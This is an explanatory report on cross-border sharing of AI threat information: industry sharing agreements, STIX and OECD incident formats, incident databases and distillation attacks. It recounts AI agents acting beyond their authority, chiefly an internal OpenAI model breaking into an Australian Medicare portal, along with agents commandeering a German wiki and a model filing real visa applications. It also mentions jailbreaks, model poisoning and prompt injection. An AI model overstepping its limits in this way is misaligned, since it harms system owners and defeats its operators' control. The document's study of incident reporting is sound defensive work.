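# International sharing of AI threat information and common security protocols

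## What AI threat intelligence is and why it has to cross borders

AI threat intelligence is information about who attacks or misuses artificial intelligence systems, how they do it and how others can detect it. The practice comes from cybersecurity, where companies and state agencies have long shared technical traces of attacks, such as a network address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. These traces, called indicators, let one organisation recognise an attack that another has already suffered. With AI, the useful information is more varied. It may be a prompt that bypasses a chatbot's safeguards, a pattern of queries typical of someone copying a model, or the discovery that a model misbehaves only when it has access to a browser and is asked a question it cannot answer.

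Most of this knowledge starts out inside a few firms. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, keep the records of what users asked and what the models did. Nearly all of these companies have their headquarters in the United States or China, but people almost everywhere use or encounter their models. A government office in a third country sees only the requests that reach its own servers, so it often cannot tell whether they came from a criminal, a foreign state or somebody's experiment. The developer may well be able to tell, and the practical problem is getting that knowledge to the office while it is still useful.

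### Sharing, reporting and response

People in the field often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum set out to distinguish them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

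Information sharing is the continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety and security knowledge, and it doesn't depend on a particular event to trigger it. Participants pass on findings because others may need them later, and they expect findings in return, so sharing depends heavily on trust. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. A law or an agreement usually requires the company to send it, though a company can also report voluntarily. Incident response is the work of containing an incident, limiting its damage and recovering from it. The company's own technical, legal and security staff normally lead it, and outside investigators or government agencies join in serious cases.

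| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After the incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Typically from company to authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Giving authorities a view of safety and security across the industry | Containment and repair |
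| Participants | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

The Forum presented the same comparison two days later at a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop. The slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), differ slightly from the brief in describing response as running in two or more directions. They also make clear that the Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. Its work is information sharing, under an agreement its members signed in 2025.

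A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that a law requiring companies to report every anomaly would produce so many reports that officials would overlook the serious ones. It also argues that companies would tell their peers less about odd results if doing so triggered a legal duty to report them. Both points are reasonable, but they come from the firms that would have to file the reports, and the Forum also wants those firms to help write the definitions. The proposal's weakness is that a company can choose not to share a near miss.

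### Three kinds of event

Some attacks target AI systems. A thief may copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. An attacker may poison training data by planting material that teaches the model to misbehave. A user may find a jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found several jailbreaks in it, one of which got past every layer of protection. Australian campaigners quoted the finding from OpenAI's documentation in EIN Presswire's *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit* (2025).

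In an attack made with AI, the attacker uses a model as a tool against any kind of target. For example, a criminal might instruct an AI agent (a system that acts through a browser, a terminal or other software) to find a way into a hospital's network. The campaigners also cited an independent evaluation in which GPT-5 solved offensive hacking exercises that earlier models had failed and showed it could plan and carry out multi-step attacks on its own.

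Other threats come from AI agents that take unauthorised actions on their own, which developers call misalignment. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026 and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing, and Google's Gemini got into several systems by guessing login details, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

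A machine under attack may receive the same requests in the same order whether the AI agent is following a criminal's orders or acting without any. Only the developer's records show what instructions the agent had. If nobody ordered the attack, the developer is also at fault, and so may be reluctant to share the best evidence of what happened.

### Flaws that lie in behaviour

A programmer fixes an ordinary software vulnerability by correcting the faulty lines of code and sending out an update for users to install. A flaw in an AI model may have no single location to correct, because the model's behaviour arises from billions of numbers that training adjusted together. The developer can train the model further or put filters around it, but both remedies work best on inputs similar to those the developer already knows about. OpenAI was patching the worst of the GPT-5 jailbreaks when it published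 its findings, and it acknowledged in the same document, as quoted by EIN Presswire, that people might discover further "universal" jailbreaks after release.

Different models can also share flaws. Developers train on overlapping text with similar methods, so an input that defeats one company's model may also defeat a competitor's. A model built from another model's weights can inherit its weaknesses, and the original developer's updates do not reach copies running on other people's computers. A warning about one model can therefore help a company in a country where nobody has yet tried the attack.

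### The Medicare portal

A case in Australia involved most of these difficulties. In June 2026 OpenAI was running an experimental, internal-only model without the full safeguards of its public products. It had asked the model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics but had trouble finding them. According to OpenAI's account, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model then took actions that nobody had authorised.

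Between four and five in the morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, still 18 June in the United States, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the national health insurance programme. The agent had found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, with no account or password. This timeline comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled in parliament on 23 November.

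Once inside, the model ran commands, read source code, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that it opened any patient's records. A better reason to believe this is that the portal holds only aggregate figures and is separate from the systems with individual claims, as Australian officials explained in Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

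OpenAI's models had visited three other public bodies as well, and IT-Online gives the company's description of each visit:

- The crime statistics bureau of New South Wales has a public mapping tool, through which a model obtained system settings, logs and website metadata. It did not obtain individuals' crime records.
- At the Victorian health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results. How much of that the department meant to be accessible is unclear.
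- From the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents took statistics that appear to have been public. Their attempts to get round the access controls failed, which makes this part of the affair a near miss.

OpenAI discovered all this in August, when it reviewed old training runs after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Its security team had written up the Medicare incident by 12 August, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public on 24 September and complained about the delay. Four days later the company apologised for the incident and called it "a new kind of cyber incident" in OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He told the members that OpenAI had waited because it wanted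 to understand more of the facts first. He had since concluded that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

Services Australia took the portal offline 88 days after the break-in, counted in Australian dates. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had no record of the incident. For at least 29 more, OpenAI knew about it but the Australian government did not. Services Australia knew for the last five days.

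Sharing could hardly have prevented the break-in, which happened within about an hour of the failed attempt elsewhere. Earlier notice could, however, have shortened the time the vulnerability stayed open. Services Australia's testers confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, so anyone else who came across it between June and then could presumably have used it too. With notice in mid-August, the agency could have closed the portal a month sooner, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) could have started looking for other intruders, and the Victorian health department could have withdrawn its exposed key. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, but the breach did not come up. According to Kwon's evidence in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach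 rules*, Altman did not know of it, although others in his company did.

Kwon's hearing established that by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations in Australia and around the world of incidents involving misaligned agents, as Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The Australian government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Albanese announced that AI companies would have to report such incidents under legislation he plans to introduce in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The recommendations are more cautious. The relevant one is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia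 Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out on the day of their release that the recommendations set no rule or starting date.

### From detection to action

For a warning to be useful, someone has to detect the event, classify it, decide to tell others and send the message, and the recipient has to understand it and act. A failure at any of these six steps can waste the work done at the others. In the Medicare case, something went wrong at nearly every step.

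Neither Australia nor OpenAI detected the breach when it happened. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have found it without OpenAI's email. OpenAI found it only by searching the records of billions of runs, and by October it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on that search, using about 7,000 processors to work through some 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age. A small developer probably could not do the same.

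OpenAI's staff thought of the incident as "a technical situation" and looked for technical counterparts, according to Kwon's evidence, quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Their email described it as a security vulnerability. Services Australia classified its impact as "low". That rating is defensible given the data taken, but a scale that measures damage to the portal doesn't account for an unreleased American model breaking into a foreign government's server while looking for a statistic.

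OpenAI decided to send the email, though no law required it to. Kwon told the committee that the company had been trying to devise its own standard but would rather lawmakers set one. OpenAI had already conceded, after the German case became public, that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment (statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

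**Transmit.** Because the sender had labeled the email a vulnerability tip, it went to an address where the public reports security holes. Staff checked that inbox once a day and reached the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. In the Forum's terms, the message was an unusual hybrid, a voluntary notice about one event sent to the government that owned the affected website.

OpenAI's first notice said its review had found no evidence of access to credentials. Eight days later a briefing for the minister repeated this assurance, and ten days after that OpenAI published the opposite. A month of fact-finding had therefore delayed the warning without making it accurate. The Frontier Model Forum had cautioned in May that deadlines which presume a finished analysis produce unreliable reports. That is a fair reason to send a short first notice and correct it later, rather than wait. Australia's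 AI Safety Institute, the body best placed to ask why a model would do such a thing, heard of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. According to Information Age, the head of security at Services Australia had been concentrating on verification and repair, and told the minister's office that he would be happy to "circle back" to the institute the following week.

**Act.** Services Australia took the portal offline at 6 p.m. on 15 September, about half an hour after it informed the Signals Directorate. That dealt with the hole in the website, but the Australian authorities had no means of acting against a model that goes round a barrier to finish its task. OpenAI did, and it cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned, served web pages from stored copies instead, and paused training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models. These measures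 confine the model but do not show whether its behaviour has changed. Real-time monitoring of training runs has at least shortened the earlier steps. Kwon told the committee that, in the week before the hearing, OpenAI had alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

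## How AI threats and incidents are recorded so that others can use them

OpenAI's email to Services Australia was written in ordinary prose, so somebody had to read it, work out what it described and decide who else needed to know. Cybersecurity teams avoid much of that work by writing threat records in fixed formats, which the recipient's software can read and act on without a person. These formats suit some AI threats well, but they are a poor fit for an agent that breaks into a website without being told to, because their designers assumed that someone is behind every attack.

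### Formats from cybersecurity

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a common language for describing threats. A STIX record consists of objects and the links between them. In an example from *DisCTI* (2026), one object stands for a known hacking group, another for spearphishing (sending emails tailored to a particular victim), and a link records that the group uses the technique. Each object has its own identification number and exists independently of the links, so an analyst who later learns the culprit's name can add it without rewriting the rest. The sender packs everything into one file, called a bundle.

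TAXII (Trusted Automated eXchange of Intelligence Information) is a set of rules for sending STIX records securely between organisations' servers. MISP is free software that companies and national response teams run on their own servers to store threat records and swap them with chosen partners. A member enters an event, attaches its indicators and sets how widely the record can be shared.

Writing a STIX bundle takes much longer than sending one, which takes seconds. *From Text to Actionable Intelligence* (2025) reports that converting a written report into STIX is still largely manual work for experts. The researchers adapted language models to do it, using 141 threat reports that yielded 4,011 objects and 2,075 links. STIX also needs extensions to record some ordinary facts. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used them for details such as a ransom demand, according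 to ONE Conference's *Standardized Incident Reporting for a Stronger Community*.

Under the Traffic Light Protocol, the sender labels a record to show who may see it. RED restricts it to the named recipients. AMBER lets them share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, GREEN opens it to the wider professional community but not the public, and CLEAR sets no limit. For example, WaterISAC's *NSA Releases Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene to Counter AI-Enhanced Targeting* (2026) carries the CLEAR label. WaterISAC is an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a membership body through which an industry pools threat information. The labels are not technically enforced, so the sender has to trust recipients to follow them.

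CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that suppliers and customers in different countries can be sure they are discussing the same one. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs the scheme. It works best when everyone agrees that a flaw exists. In late 2023 the makers of Ray, software that spreads AI computing jobs over many machines, fixed several vulnerabilities but disputed whether a missing authorisation check was a flaw or a feature. Because of the dispute, security scans left it out. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers used it for seven months to steal information and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, at an estimated cost to users of almost US$1 billion.

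Assigning a CVE number to a flaw in a model's behaviour is even harder. A CVE record normally lists the affected versions of a product and often the version that fixes the flaw, but a jailbreak may work on several companies' models and have no complete fix.

### Records made for AI

MITRE also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, which it modelled on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of hackers' methods. One ATLAS technique exploits chatbots' tendency to recommend software packages that don't exist. The attacker publishes a malicious package under a name that a chatbot has invented and waits for someone to follow the chatbot's advice. MITRE has put ATLAS into the STIX format, so a record of an AI attack can refer to an ATLAS technique just as a record of ordinary hacking refers to an ATT&CK one.

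In September 2024 MITRE and 15 partners, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase, opened a website for sharing AI incidents, with records based on a STIX bundle. Colter and colleagues consider four kinds of information vital: the AI components affected, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. Anyone can submit a case. SecurityWeek reported that organisations that do so are then considered for membership, and according to MITRE, members receive anonymised data about others' incidents. In 2025 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), MITRE's partner in the project, set out to speed up this sharing and to produce AI vulnerability reports that others could reproduce.

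The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, approached the problem from the side of harm. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, including one for product recalls, and kept 29. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the schemes. The OECD made seven mandatory:

- a title
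- a description
- the AI system's relation to the incident
- information about the submitter
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

The other 22 are optional, including the date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, and the organisation that built or used it. This makes sense if the aim is to let any member of the public file a report, since a victim may not know which model a company used. But it's a serious weakness for anyone trying to find out whether two countries have seen the same failure. Perset and colleagues allow a national authority to make more fields mandatory.

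Two public databases collect AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports from anyone, and human editors review them and group those about the same event. It had 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a set of slides by its director (McGregor, 2026). The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers cases from news outlets, mostly automatically. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the OECD monitor added about 330 reports a month in 2025, when the AI Incident Database had a total of 1,140 incidents.

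### A tampered model file

Suppose an analyst at a bank in Singapore downloads what looks like a popular image-recognition model from a public repository, but the publisher's name is one letter different from the real one. When the bank's software loads the file, hidden code runs and contacts a server abroad. This case is invented but realistic. Colter and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid ransomware in an open-source image model, where it ran automatically. The table shows how the analyst could record the discovery in STIX and on the OECD's form.

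| Question | The analyst's answer | STIX | OECD form |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it? | A model file with hidden code that runs on loading | Malware object | Description (mandatory) |
| How can others recognise it? | The file's fingerprint and the server's address | Indicator objects | No field of its own; supporting material |
| How does the attack work? | Someone altered a model and published it under a lookalike name | Attack pattern, with the ATLAS technique | Relation of the AI system to the incident (mandatory), probably "other" |
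| Who did it? | Unknown, apart from the uploading account | Threat actor object, left out for now | No field |
| Which version? | The copy uploaded on 3 November; the genuine model is safe | File object | Name and version (optional) |
| How serious is it? | No known loss so far | An extension, if partners use one | Severity (mandatory), "hazard"; harm type (mandatory), "economic/property" |
| What should others do? | Delete the file, block the address | Course of action object | Actions taken (optional) |
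| Who may see this? | Security staff in any industry | Traffic Light label, GREEN | No field |

Links then show that the fingerprint indicates the malware and that the course of action mitigates it. The bank sends the bundle over TAXII to the ISAC for financial firms, which passes it on. A hospital in Brazil that subscribes to a connected service can block the file before anyone there has read about it. The fingerprint soon becomes outdated because changing a single byte of the file changes it, but the description of the technique remains useful.

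A CVE number is necessary here only if the software that loaded the file also has a flaw. The hospital needs to know whether it already uses the file. For this, Colter and colleagues recommend an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models and other components inside a product.

STIX handles this case better than the OECD's form, which has nowhere to put an indicator that a machine could act on. The form's options for the AI system's role cover a system that fails or is misused, but not one that carries someone else's malware. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) proposes adding fields to STIX for AI-specific attacks such as model poisoning and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads), so that existing sharing systems could carry information about them. A precedent for extending STIX this way is *Toward interoperable representation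 and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence* (2025), which shows how to record a disinformation campaign as a STIX incident linked to the techniques behind it.

Instructions for responding to an incident can also have a standard format. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) contains sample instructions for detecting poisoned training data and prompt injection. They are written in CACAO, a format for security procedures that software can follow.

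### An agent in someone else's system

When the OpenAI agent entered the Medicare statistics portal, it left several details that STIX can easily record: the portal's address, the commands the agent sent and the vulnerability in the server. Four other fields are harder to record.

The first object to fill in is the threat actor, which STIX defines as a person, group or organisation acting with malicious intent. The model is none of these. OpenAI is an organisation, but it didn't order the break-in, and listing it as a threat actor would accuse it of malice that the evidence doesn't support. If the analyst leaves the object out, readers will assume that the attacker is unknown and may look for a hacker.

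Intent is no easier to record. STIX's suggested motives include "accidental", which is meant for a well-meaning employee who causes harm by mistake and hardly fits an agent that tried one health agency, failed, and went on to another. A reader most needs to know the agent's assignment, which was to find a figure for spending on skin medicines, but neither format has a separate field for it.

The affected version is ambiguous because two systems are involved. Services Australia can name the software on its server, but that identifies only the target. The source was an internal OpenAI model without a public name. Because a model in training changes with every update, OpenAI could at best identify a saved copy, which nobody outside the company can inspect.

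The fix has the same two sides, since Services Australia could close the hole, while OpenAI could only confine its models and train them further. Sometimes there is no hole to close because the website works as its owners intended. In 2026 Anthropic asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

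The OECD's form fits the Medicare case somewhat better. It has a "direct cause" option that matches the agent's role, and another for a system that acts with no human in the loop. But severity is a mandatory field, and the OECD calls an event an incident only if it led to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly have led to harm. The agent copied files and credentials but apparently no patient's records, so two careful officials could reasonably fill in that field differently. The optional field for steps to reproduce the incident may have to stay empty, because an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this difficulty came up at NIST's May workshop.

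US agencies have begun to define a category for such cases. At the May workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed separating attacks on AI systems from incidents in which AI misuse or malfunction causes harm. On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that "uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The guidance is voluntary, and according to Hoefer an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

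With this definition, an analyst can write "none" for the attacker instead of "unknown", but only the developer can do so with confidence. The operator of a hacked website would have to file the case provisionally and change the category later. Records therefore need to show who supplied each fact and how sure they were.

Others have proposed fields designed to fit agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) requires each record to give the agent's failure mechanism, using a list from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, or to state that the list doesn't cover it. The general incident databases don't require this. An opinion article in Eurasia Review, *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, suggests five headings: the assignment, the boundary crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. All five can be filled in usefully for both the Medicare break-in and the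 visa applications. This makes them a better starting point for uninstructed acts than the attacker-centred record, although they contain nothing that a firewall could use to block the next attempt.

### Press reports and confidential records

A database built from news reports can include only incidents that journalists know about. No such database could have listed the June Medicare break-in before Albanese announced it in late September. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that these sources favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English and miss slow or diffuse harm. A rising count may mean that more people use AI, that journalists cover incidents more or that each use has become more dangerous. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports a count of the AI Incident Database in which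 Tesla accounted for 39 incidents and Facebook for 36, about 6 per cent each. Both companies have many users and heavy press coverage, so the counts are weak evidence of whose systems are safer.

An entry in an incident database can cover one case or many, so the number of entries is a poor measure of the number of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Most of that range presumably comes from three entries that each summarise many people's experiences.

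Counts of agent incidents show the same problem. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive wrote that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October 2026, but his own tally of company reports and documented instances came to more than 80. It is unclear whether the 20 visa applications count as one incident or 20, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the unsettled questions. Duplicate reports also add work for editors, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) offers a method to help them match new reports with incidents already on file.

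Records built from press reports also lack technical detail. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) criticises them for omitting version numbers, and criticises AIAAIC, another public repository, for including smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre. The smog entry fits AIAAIC's own rules, because the repository deliberately collects controversies as well as incidents, but this also means that its total shouldn't be added to those of other databases.

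Developers' confidential records can contain the prompts, the model version and the sequence of actions, which journalists lack. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information that the Forum's members exchange: vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A break-in that a model carries out without being told to doesn't clearly fit any of them, although the document gives "model autonomy" as an example of a capability. Outsiders can't check how much the members share or how many records describe the same attack. If two companies report the same campaign and an editor removes the identifying details, readers may count it twice.

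Developers' monitoring also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in cloud services for generative AI, where people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of cases. McGregor argues that companies find it commercially simpler to cooperate on security than on accidents, because accident data can be used as evidence in product liability claims. If he is right, confidential collections will cover attacks better than the agent failures that the public most wants to understand.

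In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) used aviation as a model and suggested a mandatory federal repository of first-hand, validated reports, along with an anonymous reporting channel for engineers. Anonymity would make reports somewhat harder to validate, since investigators can't easily go back to an anonymous engineer for the logs.

### How consistently people classify incidents

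A shared format is of limited use if two people classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people will disagree, and that editors haven't applied any of them to the whole collection. They don't object to having several schemes, because one may describe causes and another harms. They worry more about conflicting definitions, because definitions determine what a company must report by law.

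Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examined 156 failures in a service that runs AI models. After a pilot round, engineers refined a rulebook with four types of cause, such as infrastructure failures and errors in a model's configuration. A second labelling of 31 incidents agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.89 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00), where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

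*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement (a kappa of 1.00) between its author and an engineer at Meta, who sorted 20 incidents into six classes using only the definitions. This is weaker evidence than the score suggests, because 20 matches out of 20 are still compatible with a true disagreement rate of about one case in seven. The paper also discloses that the engineer had written a work it cites.

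Both results suggest that trained specialists can agree when there are few categories and the definitions are clear. Neither study tested the OECD's severity scale or the AI Incident Database's schemes, or involved people with opposing interests. A developer and the government whose website its agent entered have different reasons to call an event serious, and they may hold different evidence. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for standard ways to describe incidents and near misses. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to examine how existing guidance on information sharing could cover technical evidence and context. A useful test would be to give officials in several countries the same file on the Medicare break-in and compare how they fill in the forms.

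## Sharing between AI companies

AI developers' confidential records hold far more detail than any public incident database. Since March 2025, a small group of six developers has had a written agreement to share parts of these records with each other. Nearly everything known about how well the agreement works comes from the participants.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The six are the Forum's members. All are American if Google DeepMind, which is based in London, is counted with its parent company. The group doesn't include xAI, Mistral in France or any Chinese developer.

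Whatever a member shares must belong to one of three categories, which the Frontier Model Forum defined in its May brief:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could make a model unsafe or insecure, such as a jailbreak or poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. A member might pass on the name of a suspected attacker, the route of the attack or a set of indicators.
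- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

The recipient may use the information for nine purposes:

- detecting threats and profiling attackers
- developing safer models, for example by generating training data to fill a known gap
- preparing incident response plans
- designing safety and security evaluations
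- strengthening safeguards against known attacks
- safety research
- writing internal safety policies and compliance procedures
- monitoring for anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse
- finding and repairing weaknesses in its own systems

The limits on use also help protect intellectual property. If Google shared a set of jailbreaks along with its model's answers, Microsoft would be allowed to train a filter on them but not a better coding assistant. Google would struggle to tell whether Microsoft had complied, since companies don't show each other their training data. The Forum says it also built legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential and comply with antitrust law.

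In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported on the first year. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the material to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from an attacker or from a biologist or security engineer with a legitimate purpose. By May the Forum claimed "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms.

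All of these claims are self-reported. Neither document gives the number of exchanges, a breakdown by member or an example of an attack that a warning stopped. The claims would be true whether all six firms shared everything they knew or two of them occasionally sent a file.

The February update also announced a pilot with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. Three months later, the Forum was still "working to expand" the arrangement and exploring what it could share with governments. It named no company that had joined. A jailbreak that works on the members' models may well work on Mistral's, but Mistral wouldn't hear about it through this channel.

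### Distillation attacks

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In a distillation attack, someone queries another company's model on a large scale, without permission, and trains a model on the answers.

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests, according to Anthropic.

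| Accused company | Exchanges | What it was after | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
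| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic described this evidence without publishing the logs or addresses behind it, so outsiders have to take the attributions largely on trust. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. That is consistent with copying, although any heavy user might want the newest model. In the same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

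AI companies have a good technical reason to share information about distillation, because a single request usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for data analysis with complete reasoning. Thousands of legitimate customers might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. If a copier divides the requests among Claude, GPT and Gemini, each developer sees only part of the pattern.

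Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". It also says partners who had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms corroborated some of its attributions. It doesn't list the indicators, but they probably include network addresses and the payment and account details its own findings relied on.

In April Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging such information through the Frontier Model Forum. Hindustan Times carried the report as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, overstates this by describing it as an announcement by all three companies.

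Bloomberg's sources said the exchange remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. Their caution is understandable because blocking a company that distills their models also protects them from a cheaper competitor, even though the Forum's agreement allows members to use shared information only for safety and security. US officials have estimated that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year, according to one of the sources.

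The US government has since made the same accusation. A White House memo in April, quoted by ASIS International, alleged coordinated campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. They urged developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare activity across their services, and advised developers to subtly alter the answers they give to users they suspect of copying their models.

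The agencies named the models that each company had allegedly copied, but some of these details are wrong or irrelevant. They wrote that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September. DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. Later versions of V3 could have drawn on both models, but not within the dates the agencies gave. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to use.

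OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a further case. The company reported that from early July onwards, users manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning, the internal working that users don't normally see. The users hadn't broken OpenAI's encryption or entered a database.

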